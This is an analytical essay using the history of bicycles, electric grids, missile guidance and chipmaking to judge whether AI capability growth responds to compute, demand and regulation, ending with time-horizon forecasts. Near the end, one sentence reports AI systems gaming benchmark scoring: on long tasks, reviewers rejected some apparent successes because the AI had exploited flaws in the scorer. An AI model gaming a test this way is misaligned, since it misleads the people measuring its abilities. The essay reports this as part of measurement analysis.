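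### The people a dispute leaves out

In 1993 the political theorist Langdon Winner criticized constructivist historians for explaining how a technology arose but neglecting what it does to people. He also complained that they study the groups who took part in a dispute and overlook those kept out of it.

The second charge is only partly fair to Pinch and Bijker. They treat women as a separate group of cyclists, and quote an 1885 advice column that told a young lady that cycling was "not in itself sinful" and might be excusable if she had no other way to reach church. They also include the "anti-cyclists", who threw stones at riders and pushed sticks into their wheels. But their first test of whether a group is relevant is whether the machine means anything to its members, and that test can miss people with a great deal at stake. The air tyre helped create an enormous demand for rubber. In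 the 1890s agents of King Leopold II of Belgium forced people in the Congo to collect it, and killed or maimed many who brought in too little. The tyre affected these people far more than it did any racing cyclist, but few of them can have seen a bicycle.

*The Social Construction of Technology*, a critique from 2002, makes the related complaint that the approach neglects social structure. It summarizes the theory as saying that design continues until the machine no longer poses a problem to any relevant group. But a group can also drop out of an argument because it has run out of money or because nobody will listen to it, and a historian who sees the argument stop may then wrongly conclude that the group agreed.

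Winner's point about consequences matters most for a forecaster. A history that ends at closure leaves out how people later respond to harm, and most takeoff models leave this out too.

### Electric power and the component that lags

*Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* (Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, 2018) summarises the phases that Hughes thought large technical systems pass through. An inventor first develops a device and finds engineers and financiers for it. Others carry it to new places, and the system grows. It then gathers momentum and also acquires a style, a local character shaped by geography, law, culture and economic structure. Hughes did not think the phases always follow one another neatly, and they can overlap.

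As a technological system grows, some component usually falls behind and holds back the rest. Hughes called this a reverse salient, after the military term for a stretch of front line that has dropped behind its neighbours. In one of his examples, shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron ones and installed electric motors, both of which disturbed the magnetic compass. Guns were also gaining range, which magnified the effect of any compass error. Elmer Sperry and several other inventors therefore concentrated on the compass, funded by a growing arms race, and by the eve of the First World War they had introduced the gyrocompass, which does not rely on magnetism.

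This helps explain why progress can look smooth from a distance. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* reports that many people worked on each known obstacle in electric power, often solving it independently at about the same time. Removing any one inventor would have made little difference, which supports the determinist's view. But the inventors knew what to work on because a system already existed and its owners wanted it to grow. Without the guns and the arms race, Sperry would have had a smaller problem to solve and less money for the work.

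### The battle of the currents

Thomas Edison's first power stations supplied direct current at low voltage, and distance was their reverse salient. A wire loses power in proportion to the square of the current it carries, so raising the voltage tenfold delivers the same power with a tenth of the current and a hundredth of the loss. Transformers made it easy to raise the voltage of alternating current, but nobody had a cheap way to do this with direct current. Edison's stations could therefore serve only the streets around them unless their owners spent heavily on copper.

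*Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* argues that engineers could probably have made direct current work with suitable breakthroughs, and that finance, the press, public opinion and the engineering schools all influenced the industry's eventual choice of alternating current. Power companies now send direct current over very long distances at high voltage, which is some evidence that it could have worked. But the equipment that made this practical arrived only in the middle of the twentieth century, so direct current was a much weaker alternative in 1890 than it became over the next sixty years.

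The dispute ended in a compromise. Engineers developed rotary converters, which turned alternating current into direct current, so a utility could bring in power from a distant station and feed it into the direct-current network it already owned. Edison's firm also merged in 1892 with a rival that made alternating-current equipment, and the new company, General Electric, later agreed to share patents with its main competitor, Westinghouse. Hardly anyone had to scrap working equipment at once. New York's electricity company disconnected its last direct-current customers only in 2007, which shows how long old equipment can stay in use after a competing technology prevails.

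### Three cities with the same science

After closure on the type of current, people could still build very different electrical systems. Early in the twentieth century, Chicago had a single consolidated network with several large power stations. According to Hughes, Greater London had 65 electrical utilities, about 70 small generating stations and 49 types of supply system, with 10 frequencies and 24 voltages for distribution. The electricity in a Londoner's home, office and street lamps could be of three different kinds.

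London's electricity was expensive, partly because of a low load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand. If customers need 100 megawatts at the busiest moment but only 30 on average, the load factor is 30%, and most of the equipment sits idle most of the time. A large network can raise its load factor by combining customers who need power at different times, such as tramways and factories by day and homes in the evening. London's small networks had less opportunity to do this.

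Hughes found that British engineers were no worse than those in America and Germany. British physics was excellent, the universities taught much the same courses, and London's stations were well designed and often used imported equipment. The main difference was that from 1882 Parliament passed a series of laws that kept electricity supply within local authority boundaries, so that those authorities could regulate the companies or buy them. The engineers' professional body protested against "arbitrary boundaries, mostly of medieval ecclesiastical origin". Berlin was more like Chicago, with a few large stations in the centre. A private company worked there under a contract that gave the city a share of its revenue.

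All three cities had access to the same knowledge, so knowledge can't explain the differences between them. The comparison can't prove that Parliament caused all of London's trouble, since the cities differed in many ways at once. Parliament's rules also didn't last. A 1926 law set up a national board to connect Britain's most efficient stations, and within about ten years the country had a national grid. Political choices had changed the timing of consolidation by decades but hadn't prevented it. Some choices about the system's form have lasted longer. Britain standardised on 50 cycles a second and America on 60, and both have kept those frequencies because changing now would mean replacing or adjusting a vast amount of machinery.

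### Where momentum comes from

Hughes took the word momentum from physics. A mature system has mass, which includes its machines and buildings and the companies, agencies, professional societies and schools attached to it. Its velocity is its rate of growth, and it has a direction because the people in it share goals. All this makes it much harder to switch to a different system. Engineers have skills that would be worth less elsewhere, factories have tools that make parts for the existing system, and banks have lent money against it.

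The momentum metaphor can mislead because a stone keeps moving when nobody is pushing it, whereas a technology needs continued support. MacKenzie agrees that a persistent pattern of technical change has momentum, but "never momentum *of its own*". Sovacool and colleagues similarly describe continuity as something that people who benefit from the present system must work to maintain. A power network, for example, needs wages, repairs, new orders and favorable laws every year. When someone claims that a technology has become unstoppable, it is useful to ask who is paying to keep it going and what would make them stop.

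### What comes after momentum

Hughes thought only something as large as a war could disrupt a mature system. Sovacool and colleagues think his account stops too early, and add three phases that they distinguish largely by who controls the system.

| Phase | Who has control | How it happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconfiguration | Mostly the same people as before | Operators link up with other networks, choose more profitable customers or adapt to outside pressure | British shipping firms that changed from sail to steam |
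| Contestation | Nobody securely | Operators cling to old arrangements as conditions change, or an accident forces the issue | South African electricity, British railways |
| Stagnation and decline | Operators lose it | Users move to a competing system | American streetcars |

South Africa's state electricity monopoly, Eskom, is one of their examples of slow contestation, which they call drift. A government programme brought in independent producers, many of them using wind and solar power, and their bid prices fell by more than half in three years. Eskom responded by delaying contracts with them. Contestation can also start suddenly. In October 2000 a broken rail caused a fatal train crash at Hatfield in England. The railway imposed emergency speed limits at 81 places that day, and inspectors found so many other cracked rails that the number of limits reached 850 by the end of November.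 Institutions and finances across the industry had to change.

A technology can decline surprisingly fast once people have an alternative. In 1914 streetcars provided all the public transport in American cities. By 1937 half of the cities with public transport had only buses, and 4% had only streetcars. Buses were faster and more comfortable, and passengers could get off at the kerb instead of in the middle of the road. Millions of families had also bought cars. The streetcar companies had tracks, power supplies and political influence (they had used the law to put most of their early motorised competitors out of business), but they still lost their passengers.

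Sovacool and colleagues warn that the phases can overlap, that systems often return from contestation to reconfiguration, and that established systems rarely disappear. A scheme this flexible can fit almost any history after the event, and it cannot predict when a phase will end. Its cases do show that systems can lose momentum. They also suggest that a mature system is most vulnerable when its users have a good substitute. A regulator who wants to redirect a technology could help provide one.

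### Missile guidance

The accuracy of nuclear missiles seems much harder to explain by social shaping. From 1945 onwards, American missile guidance improved with each generation. Engineers measure accuracy by circular error probable, the radius around the target within which half of the warheads should land. The steady fall in that radius looks purely technical, and many people who studied the arms race thought nobody could have stopped it.

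MacKenzie interviewed many of the engineers and officials involved for an earlier book, *Inventing Accuracy*. Dietrich Schroeer's 1994 review for the American Physical Society summarizes MacKenzie's findings. The US Air Force wanted to destroy military targets such as missile silos, which survive unless a warhead lands very close, so it paid for more accuracy in every generation. The Navy intended its submarine missiles for retaliation against cities, where a few hundred metres hardly matter, and it opposed greater accuracy.

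The Navy's guidance systems improved anyway, and the reason is instructive. If a missile's only fault is a small error in its direction, then

miss distance ≈ range × angular error.

An angular error of one part in 10,000 puts a warhead 200 metres off target after 2,000 kilometres and 700 metres off after 7,000. The Navy wanted longer ranges, which let submarines hide in more of the ocean, so it needed better instruments just to keep the miss distance the same. It pursued greater accuracy in earnest only when its mission changed, and its Trident II missile, in service from 1990, could destroy silos. A graph of instrument quality would make it seem that the Navy had been pursuing accuracy all along.

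People also had a choice of guidance methods. A missile can steer by radio, the stars, satellites or inertial guidance, in which onboard instruments track every change in its motion. The gyroscopes for inertial guidance also came in competing kinds, which floated in liquid, ran on a film of gas or hung in an electric field. According to Schroeer, the force of personalities often decided these choices. The most important personality was Charles Stark Draper, who ran a laboratory at MIT. Hughes explains that Draper's laboratory preferred to work on accuracy, which it was good at, and sometimes put it ahead of reliability and cost. Other laboratories and manufacturers put reliability and cost first.

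Airlines made different demands on the same basic technology. A system whose error grew by about one nautical mile per hour of flight was accurate enough to cross an ocean, because pilots could use radio beacons once they approached land. Airlines wanted equipment that was cheap to run and seldom broke down, so manufacturers worked on that, and there was no race for accuracy in civil navigation like the one in missiles. A new instrument, the laser gyroscope, eventually took over aircraft navigation. MacKenzie attributed its success largely to a self-fulfilling prophecy, according to a review of his work in Books and Culture.

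Schroeer accepts that greater accuracy was not inevitable but thinks that MacKenzie underrates how strongly an attractive technology can influence decisions. The more "sweet and beautiful" an invention looks to its makers, he argues, the harder it is for institutions to refuse it. The very accurate guidance system for the MX missile existed before anyone had chosen to develop the missile, which is good evidence that engineers can supply a technology before there is demand for it. But the engineers who built that system worked in a laboratory that had depended on military contracts for years, and the airlines were never drawn to the same technology. Technical opportunity seems to have mattered most where a rich customer already wanted something close to what the engineers could offer.

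### When a curve records an agreement

A measure can improve steadily because organisations have agreed to improve it. This agreement can be tacit, since it is enough that they all judge new products by that measure and expect their rivals to improve it.

MacKenzie found that from the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, supercomputer designers broadly expected speeds to rise tenfold every five years, or double about every 18 months, and used this expectation to decide how fast their next machine had to be. The designer of the ETA10 supercomputer told MacKenzie that he had aimed for ten times the speed of its predecessor. A chip expert advised him that better components would give a factor of about four, so he got the remaining factor of 2.5 by running processors in parallel. The expectation also limited ambition, because a machine much faster than necessary would have cost more and been more likely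 to fail. Someone plotting the results would have seen a smooth exponential and might have attributed it to the nature of computers, even though designers' expectations had helped produce it.

Bookkeeping can have a similar effect. The historian Judith McGaw found that papermakers in early nineteenth-century America kept accounts that obscured the cost of capital and highlighted the cost of labour, which made it easier to justify replacing workers with machines. If owners had tracked fuel costs as closely as labour costs, they might have bought different machines.

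The AI time horizon deserves the same suspicion. Its tasks are mostly the kind of computing work that AI companies sell to customers and need for their own research, so some of its rise may reflect what the companies chose to work on. If their customers began to care much more about reliability or price, the doubling time could lengthen even though nobody had reached a technical limit.

The comparison is weakened by the fact that a better missile gyroscope improves guidance and not much else, whereas extra training compute tends to make a language model better at many things, including some that nobody was aiming for. So a change in priorities would probably affect any single measure of AI more than the overall trend. A trend that depends on institutions also isn't necessarily fragile, since the American military paid for better guidance for more than four decades.

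An analyst can look for evidence in a neighbouring use of the same technology where buyers wanted something else, as MacKenzie did with missiles and airliners. For AI, this might mean comparing coding with a skill that earns companies little money. If both improve at the same rate, general technical progress is probably the cause. If coding improves much faster, deliberate effort is a more likely explanation, although coding may also be easier to train because a computer can check the answers.

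### What stories can't measure

The bicycle, the power grid and the guided missile all succeeded, so they are a biased sample. Suppose twenty new systems attract enthusiastic backers and three of them gain momentum. A reader who studies only those three will conclude that enthusiasm always leads to momentum. Pinch and Bijker reduce the problem by explaining failed bicycles in the same terms as successful ones, but these were failed versions of a machine that succeeded. Sovacool and colleagues concede that theories of large technical systems may overemphasize successful coordination and underemphasize conflict and failure. A fairer sample would include technologies that people abandoned altogether.

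Historians also get things wrong. In 2002 the cycling historian Nick Clayton accused Pinch and Bijker of basing their history of the bicycle on unreliable secondary sources, and they published a reply. An error of this kind matters more to a theory based on a few detailed cases than to a statistical study of fifty technologies.

The biggest difficulty for forecasters is that narrative histories rarely contain rates of progress. We know that the safety bicycle took nineteen years to become standard, but not how long it would have taken without racing. London's engineers blamed Parliament for their troubles, probably rightly, but to measure the delay, a historian would have to know what the engineers would have built under Chicago's rules. Like Jedlička's argument, histories suggest that people's response to harm (b in the toy equation) is not zero, but they don't show how large it is.

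Histories of technology can still help a modeller find useful data. As with Wright's and Moore's laws, an analyst needs a sharp break to separate the effects of time and effort, and historians are good at finding those breaks. Parliament passed laws in 1882 and 1926 that changed the rules for electricity while the science continued much as before. Comparing prices and output before and after each law would therefore reveal more about the effect of policy than another century of smooth growth would.

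## Testing whether progress responds to effort and demand

As long as production grows at a steady rate, Moore's law (cost falls with time) and Wright's law (cost falls with cumulative production) fit the data equally well. Suppose that an industry's cumulative production grows by 30% a year while its unit cost falls by 10% a year. The two rates give Wright's exponent:

w = −log(0.9) / log(1.3) ≈ 0.40

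Cost is then proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −0.40, so each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by about 24%. Both laws forecast another 10% fall next year. If growth in cumulative production drops to 5%, Moore's law still forecasts a 10% fall, but Wright's law forecasts only

1 − 1.05^(−0.40) ≈ 2%.

After ten years at the slower rate, the product would cost 35% of its starting price if Moore's law is right and 82% if Wright's law is right.

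Economists call this an identification problem, because the data can't identify which of several explanations is true. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) encountered it in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, which used data on 62 technologies. They fitted each law to the costs known at some past date and used it to forecast later costs. Wright's law did slightly better than Moore's, but the choice of law affected the forecast errors only about a tenth as much as the choice of technology. An equation that included both time and production fitted past costs well but forecast later ones badly, which is common when an equation has to separate the effects of two variables that have nearly always risen together. In their comparison of 51 products, Lafond and colleagues found that when one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off by a similar amount in the same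 direction.

Even a halt in output growth may not distinguish the laws quickly. After a long period of 30% growth, cumulative production is about 4.3 times the latest year's output. If output then stays flat, cumulative production still grows by 23% the next year, and that rate takes about 17 years to fall to 5%. For the rate to fall to 5% in the first year, output would have to drop by 78%.

### When low prices cause high production

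Suppose experience has no effect on cost. Cost falls by 10% a year because of discoveries made elsewhere, and the price falls with it. Buyers respond by purchasing 17% more each year, and rising incomes add another 11%, so production grows by 30% a year (1.17 × 1.11 ≈ 1.30). An analyst who plots cost against cumulative production will find a Wright exponent of 0.40, as before, and might advise a government to subsidise production, even though producing more would not lower the cost.

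The economist William Nordhaus stated this objection to experience curves in general form. Answering it requires a case in which something other than price determined how much people bought, and production rose and fell sharply enough that it was no longer closely correlated with time.

### American arms production

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found such a case in the Second World War. American defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and orders then followed the needs of the battlefield. A review board explained in 1943 that in war "the criterion is not low costs but victory." Price had been one of 12 criteria that officials listed for placing contracts in 1940, but it was not among the three on their list of March 1942.

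The economists assembled three sets of data. One covers the hours of labour needed to build each of 152 aircraft, ships, vehicles and other products, often at a particular plant. Another gives early and late wartime costs for 523 military products, partly from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the National Archives. The last consists of price indices for contracts placed by branches of the War Department. They then estimated, with some variations between datasets,

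change in log cost = −m − w × (change in log experience),

where experience means cumulative production, including an estimate of what factories had made before the war. The constant m is the fall in cost that would occur in a month when the factory made nothing, and w is Wright's exponent.

The labour hours needed per unit fell by about 6.6% a month. Experience grew by 20.1% a month and w was 0.217, so experience accounts for 0.217 × 20.1 ≈ 4.4 percentage points of the fall. Time accounts for the other 2.2 points, or a third of the fall.

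| Wartime data | Average monthly fall | Share credited to time | Share left for experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit (152 series) | 6.6% | 33% | 67% |
| Cost per unit (523 products) | 0.8% | 60% | 40% |
| Contract prices (War Department branches) | 0.8% | 54% | 46% |

On average across the three, growth in cumulative production accounts for roughly half of the fall in cost. In the example at the start of this section, an equal split would mean that cutting that growth from 30% to 5% reduces the annual fall in cost from 10% to about 6%, so progress would slow but continue.

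The estimates for labour are the most convincing. When the economists allowed each branch of the War Department its own time trend, the effect of experience on contract prices disappeared, although the margin of error was wide. Contract prices are also weaker evidence because government negotiators often used Wright's law to work out what a manufacturer's costs ought to be, so some of the pattern in prices may reflect the negotiators' belief in the law. The effect of experience also varied greatly between products, so the average of one-half is a poor guide to any single technology.

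"Time" in these results also includes a good deal of human effort. It covers everything that lowered costs independently of how many units of a product had already been built, such as improvements borrowed from other industries. Federal research grew very fast during the war, and the economists had no monthly figures for it by product, so some of the progress they attributed to time and to experience may have come from research. Their study shows that a large part of progress didn't depend on a product's own output, but not that this part would have happened regardless of what people did.

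### More researchers for each doubling

Gordon Moore's law was originally about computer chips, and economists later used his name for steady improvement in general. In 1965 he predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year. According to Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, Moore changed this to every two years in 1975, and people in the industry later settled on 18 months because chips were improving faster than that. The number of components rises so steadily on a graph that one could easily mistake the passage of time for the cause.

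The effort behind the graph rose sharply. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, so if growth stays the same while the number of researchers rises 18-fold, productivity falls to an eighteenth of its earlier level.

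Some economists object to calling this "harder". A commentary in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that chips had gone through about 25 doublings since the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added tens of millions of times as much density as the first, and it is not surprising that it took more people. The OECD illustrates the same disagreement with American corn. From 1980 to 2008, a roughly constant research effort added about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. That was 1.5% of the yield at the beginning and 1% at the end, so research productivity fell by a third if we measure growth in percentages but did not fall if we measure it in bushels. The choice of words matters little for a forecaster, because anyone who extends an exponential curve assumes that somebody will keep paying for the extra researchers.

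A rough calculation shows how much the extra researchers may have mattered. Let S be chip density relative to the early 1970s and R the number of researchers, and suppose, much as the AI Futures Project does for software, that

growth rate of S = R × S^(−β).

Since growth held steady while R rose 18-fold, S^β must also have risen 18-fold. If the industry had kept R at its original level, the equation implies that S^β would have risen by a factor of only 1 + ln 18 ≈ 3.9 over the same period. Density would have doubled about 12 times instead of 25, since ln 3.9 / ln 18 is 47%. Chips would then be a few thousand times as dense as in the early 1970s, instead of more than 30 million times. The calculation assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If they duplicate one another's work so much that doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers, the 47% becomes 62%.

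The figures on researchers don't prove this. The number of researchers also rose fairly smoothly, so the identification problem returns. Chips might have improved anyway, and firms might have hired more scientists because they were getting rich. But if research made no difference, competing firms had every reason to save the money, and it is hard to believe that they all wasted it for forty years.

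The steady curve may mislead in the same way as the temperature in a house with a good thermostat. The house stays at 20 degrees all winter while the boiler burns more fuel on colder days. Someone who compared only the temperature and the fuel bill would find no relation. They might conclude that the boiler does nothing, but they would have to turn it off to find out what it does.

### The chip industry's roadmap

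Chip companies had something like a thermostat, because they planned around the trend. *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) describes a three-day workshop that Moore chaired in Texas in 1992, where about 200 people from companies, universities and government wrote a plan for the next 15 years. For each generation of chips, they set the size of the smallest features, the number of components and the cost of processing a square centimetre of silicon. They divided that cost into budgets, with 35% for lithography, the process that prints the circuit pattern.

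When the planners revised the roadmap in 1994, they assumed that chip complexity would keep quadrupling every three years until 2010. Many experts doubted this, but the planners kept the assumption because "no expectation or algorithm for slowing was agreed upon". SEMATECH, the industry's research consortium in Austin, adopted the roadmap as its strategic plan, and the US government used it to help decide which research to fund. Chipmakers from Europe and Asia joined in 1998, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, and the international version lasted until 2016.

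A chipmaker needs a plan like this because shrinking a circuit takes machines and materials from other firms, which must start work years ahead. Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, argues that Moore and his colleagues at Intel promoted Moore's law for this reason, and helped set up the roadmaps to control the direction and pace of the whole industry. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, calls the law a self-fulfilling prophecy. This goes too far if it means that any target would have worked, since no amount of planning would have quadrupled complexity every three months.

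In 1991, the year before Moore's workshop, nearly 100 representatives of industry, universities and government met in North Carolina to consider whether they could reach a new generation of chips ahead of the existing forecasts. Spencer and Seidel report a general sense in the industry that the technology could advance faster, but also doubts about whether this would be worth the money. So at least some of the people who kept to the curve thought they could have gone faster but weren't sure they wanted to.

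Chip prices also fell much less steadily than chip complexity grew. Flamm reports that the price of computer memory, adjusted for quality, fell by about 40% a year from 1975 to 1985, by 20% a year over the next nine years, and by 64% a year from late 1995 to late 1998. The slow period included trade disputes, active government policy and, near its end, a burst of demand for personal computers. These events overlap too much to tell from the dates alone which of them slowed the fall in prices.

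Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes the chip-industry executive Wally Rhines, who disagrees with explanations based on planning and considers the learning curve nearly a law of nature. The cost of an electronic switch kept falling along the same curve as engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits, long before anyone wrote a roadmap. This is good evidence that the trend did not depend on one industry committee. But the learning curve is another name for Wright's law, so even if nature fixed its slope, how fast an industry moves along it would still depend on how many switches people made and bought.

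### Tests for other technologies

An analyst can look for an event that changed effort or demand for reasons unrelated to the technology's prospects, and then see whether progress changed too. Wartime orders are the clearest example. A large subsidy can also serve, but governments like to subsidise products that already seem likely to get cheaper, so the price may have fallen anyway. A surge in demand usually changes other things as well. Lafond and colleagues cite Peter Thompson's study of the Liberty cargo ships. He found that the rise in shipyards' productivity, which economists had earlier attributed to experience, came mostly from additional capital.

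A surge is also a weaker guide to a slump than one might expect, because workers keep much of what they have learned. At Ford, monthly output of the M-20 armoured car peaked in September 1943 and then dropped steeply, but the labour needed for each car kept falling. At Boeing's Seattle plant, Kazuhiro Mishina found that workers building the B-17 bomber stopped becoming more productive once the plant scaled back production. A policymaker who wants to slow a technology should therefore look for cases where effort fell.

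Funding cuts provide such cases, but they often follow disappointment. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had failed to live up to its promises, and support for most British AI research then shrank. Slow progress therefore caused some of the low funding in those years, and an analyst who attributes the whole link to the cut will exaggerate the effect of money. An analyst can also underestimate the effect, because projects already under way may produce results for years after a cut and scientists may find other sponsors. A cut that a government imposes on every field during a budget crisis is better evidence than one aimed at a field because its results were disappointing. The analyst should also count the remaining money and researchers from all sources, not just the budget that shrank.

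An analyst studying a ban has to find out whether people obeyed it. They may stockpile equipment before it takes effect, move abroad, or keep working but stop publishing, in which case a count of papers will show a collapse in research that never happened. Bans can also look more powerful than they are because legislatures find it easiest to ban things that few people want or that have good substitutes. And a ban on one input gives researchers a reason to use it more efficiently, as American chip export controls may have done for Chinese AI labs.

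Comparing countries seems to solve many of these problems, since worldwide trends affect both sides of the comparison, but it can mislead because knowledge and people cross borders. Suppose two countries of equal size each improve a technology by 10% a year until one restricts research. Its rate falls to 6%, and some of its scientists move to the other country, where the rate rises to 12%. An analyst who took the 6-point gap between the countries as the effect on world progress would overstate it sixfold, because their average rate fell by only 1 point, from 10% to 9%.

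Copying has the opposite effect. If firms in the restricting country can use their neighbour's discoveries, both countries may slow down together, leaving a gap close to zero even if the restriction did great damage. Lafond and colleagues cite evidence of strong learning between firms in different countries in the memory-chip industry, so this is a serious risk in the kind of technology that AI depends on. Comparing world progress before and after the restriction also helps, but it brings back the problem of separating the restriction's effect from everything else that happened at the time.

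Before running any of these tests, the analyst should estimate how large a change to expect and how long it would take to show. In the example at the start of this section, Moore's law predicted a 10% annual fall in cost and Wright's law a 2% fall, a gap of 8 points. If random events typically move the annual figure up or down by 10 points, the average over n years has a standard error of 10/√n points. The gap reaches twice the standard error only after a little over six years, so the absence of a clear slowdown one year after a cut is almost no evidence that progress is unstoppable.

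## Calculating how AI capability responds to compute and automated research

Compute for AI has grown too steadily since 2019 for analysts to run most of these tests. No war or budget crisis has abruptly cut the leading labs' supply of chips, so analysts have to calculate the effect of a cut from a model. The compute forecast by Whitfill and colleagues is a good starting point because it uses only two equations. Its main limitation is that it treats chips as the only input to research, and the answer changes once AI systems begin to do researchers' work.

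### From chips to time horizons

The first equation turns effective compute into a time horizon:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the 50% time horizon and C is training compute. A is the algorithmic multiplier. If A is 10, better methods have made each unit of compute worth ten of the original units. F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how methods improve:

dA/dt ∝ E^λ × A^(1−β)

E is the compute a lab uses for experiments, and ∝ means "is proportional to". A larger λ means extra experiments bring more progress. As in the AI Futures Model, a larger β makes further improvements harder to find, but this equation leaves out people's work.

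Dividing both sides by A gives its growth rate:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

The top of the fraction rises as the lab buys chips, and the bottom rises as it uses up the easy ideas. If the top rises faster, A speeds up, which makes the bottom rise faster too, until the two keep pace with each other. From then on,

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this adjustment takes only months when compute is growing as fast as it has been.

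Now let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. The horizon's growth rate is γ times the growth of effective compute, which is the growth of C plus the growth of A. If labs split their research compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, C and E both grow at the same rate g, and

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

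This means that the horizon's growth is proportional to compute growth as long as γ doesn't change. To show that it hasn't changed, Whitfill and colleagues use two "stylized facts", or broad regularities in data: the time horizon and research compute have both grown at constant rates. If those rates and λ/β are constant, γ must be too. F is then a power law, so doubling effective compute always multiplies the horizon by the same factor.

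In earlier work on OpenAI, Ho and Whitfill estimated λ/β at about 0.95, and the newer paper estimates γ at about 0.45. These estimates imply that the horizon grows 0.45 × 1.95 ≈ 0.9 times as fast as compute. In the OpenAI data from 2018 to 2025, the horizon and compute grew at nearly the same rate, so the estimates fit the data fairly well.

### What a slowdown would do

With a doubling time of seven months, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(36/7) ≈ 35 in three years. If compute growth halves, each doubling takes 14 months and the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(36/14) ≈ 6 over the same period.

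A regulator also has to decide which compute to limit. If a government froze the size of training runs but let labs keep expanding their experiments, the horizon's growth would fall by about half, from γ × 1.95g to γ × 0.95g. This would slow progress about as much as halving the growth of all research compute. Experiments also use more research compute than training does. In one calculation, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute.

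For their own forecast, they used OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumed that computing power per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. This implies that compute will grow much as before until about 2028 and then more slowly. They forecast that an AI able to complete one-month tasks half the time will arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 under the simple trend. For an AI that completes these tasks 80% of the time, the forecast is seven years later than the trend suggests.

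Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the doublings they need happen after progress slows. If the doubling time rises from 7 to 14 months in 2028, a milestone that is two doublings away then is delayed by 14 months, and one that is eight doublings away is delayed by 56. A government that limits compute should therefore expect little delay to imminent milestones and a long delay to distant ones.

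### What the Llama and Qwen models can test

Whitfill and colleagues tested the first equation on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family used nearly the same methods but very different amounts of training compute, so A stayed fixed while C varied. If F is a power law, graphing the horizon against compute, with both on logarithmic scales, should give a straight line for each family, and the two lines should have the same slope.

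A single slope fit the data well, accounting for 90.6% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. The 30 data points spanned about four orders of magnitude of compute. The trend levelled off at the top, possibly because all the Llama models were trained on the same body of text, which left the biggest with too little data for its size. When the researchers replaced each model's actual compute with the least that could have reached the same training loss, the share of variation explained rose to 94.9%.

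A curved line fits even better, at 97.2%, and it bends towards smaller returns from each extra unit of compute. With the curve, the slowdown delays the one-week horizon by seven years, compared with two years for the straight line. The choice between the lines is not settled, because the data come from only two families and most of the horizons are estimates from other benchmarks.

The bigger weakness is in the second equation, which this experiment doesn't test. Because the experiment held methods fixed, it shows that compute matters to a model with given methods, but not that experiments caused the methods to improve. Suppose instead that A rose 3.5-fold every year no matter how many experiments labs ran. This is Whitfill and colleagues' own estimate of past algorithmic progress, though their 95% confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold. Combined with a seven-month doubling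 time, it implies that training compute supplied about half of past growth. Halving compute growth would then slow the horizon's growth by only about a quarter, and the horizon would grow about 14-fold in three years instead of 6-fold.

Both versions fit the data up to 2025, because compute and the time horizon both grew steadily throughout. The choice between 6 and 14 therefore depends on the model's assumption about experiments. That assumption is reasonable, since labs spend enormous sums on experiments and would be unlikely to do so if experiments didn't help. But like the argument about chip researchers, this one doesn't establish how large the effect is.

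### The forecast meets 2026

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported the seven-month doubling time and gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of about 50 minutes. On that trend, the best model a year later should have reached a little under three hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's data put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, and the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days (95% confidence interval: 104 to 158).

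A doubling time of 129 days produces a 360-fold rise over three years, and half that growth rate produces a 19-fold rise. Opus 4.6 was 3.8 doublings short of the one-month milestone, which is about 167 working hours. At the recent pace, those doublings would take until about June 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projection begins. The forecast delay from 2029 to 2033 would then almost disappear, although later milestones could still be delayed by years.

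Measurement errors probably don't explain the faster pace. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would shift a milestone by about five months at the recent pace. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes as illegitimate, for example because the AI had exploited a flaw in the scoring.

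A more awkward problem is that some doublings are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold rises. A lab could have made the easier gain with little extra compute, so it is risky to assume that γ is the same for long tasks as for short ones.

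Chip sales also pose a problem for the compute model. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a drop of about half in doublings per year. If research compute at the leading labs followed the same path, the model would have predicted slower growth in time horizons, but that growth sped up.

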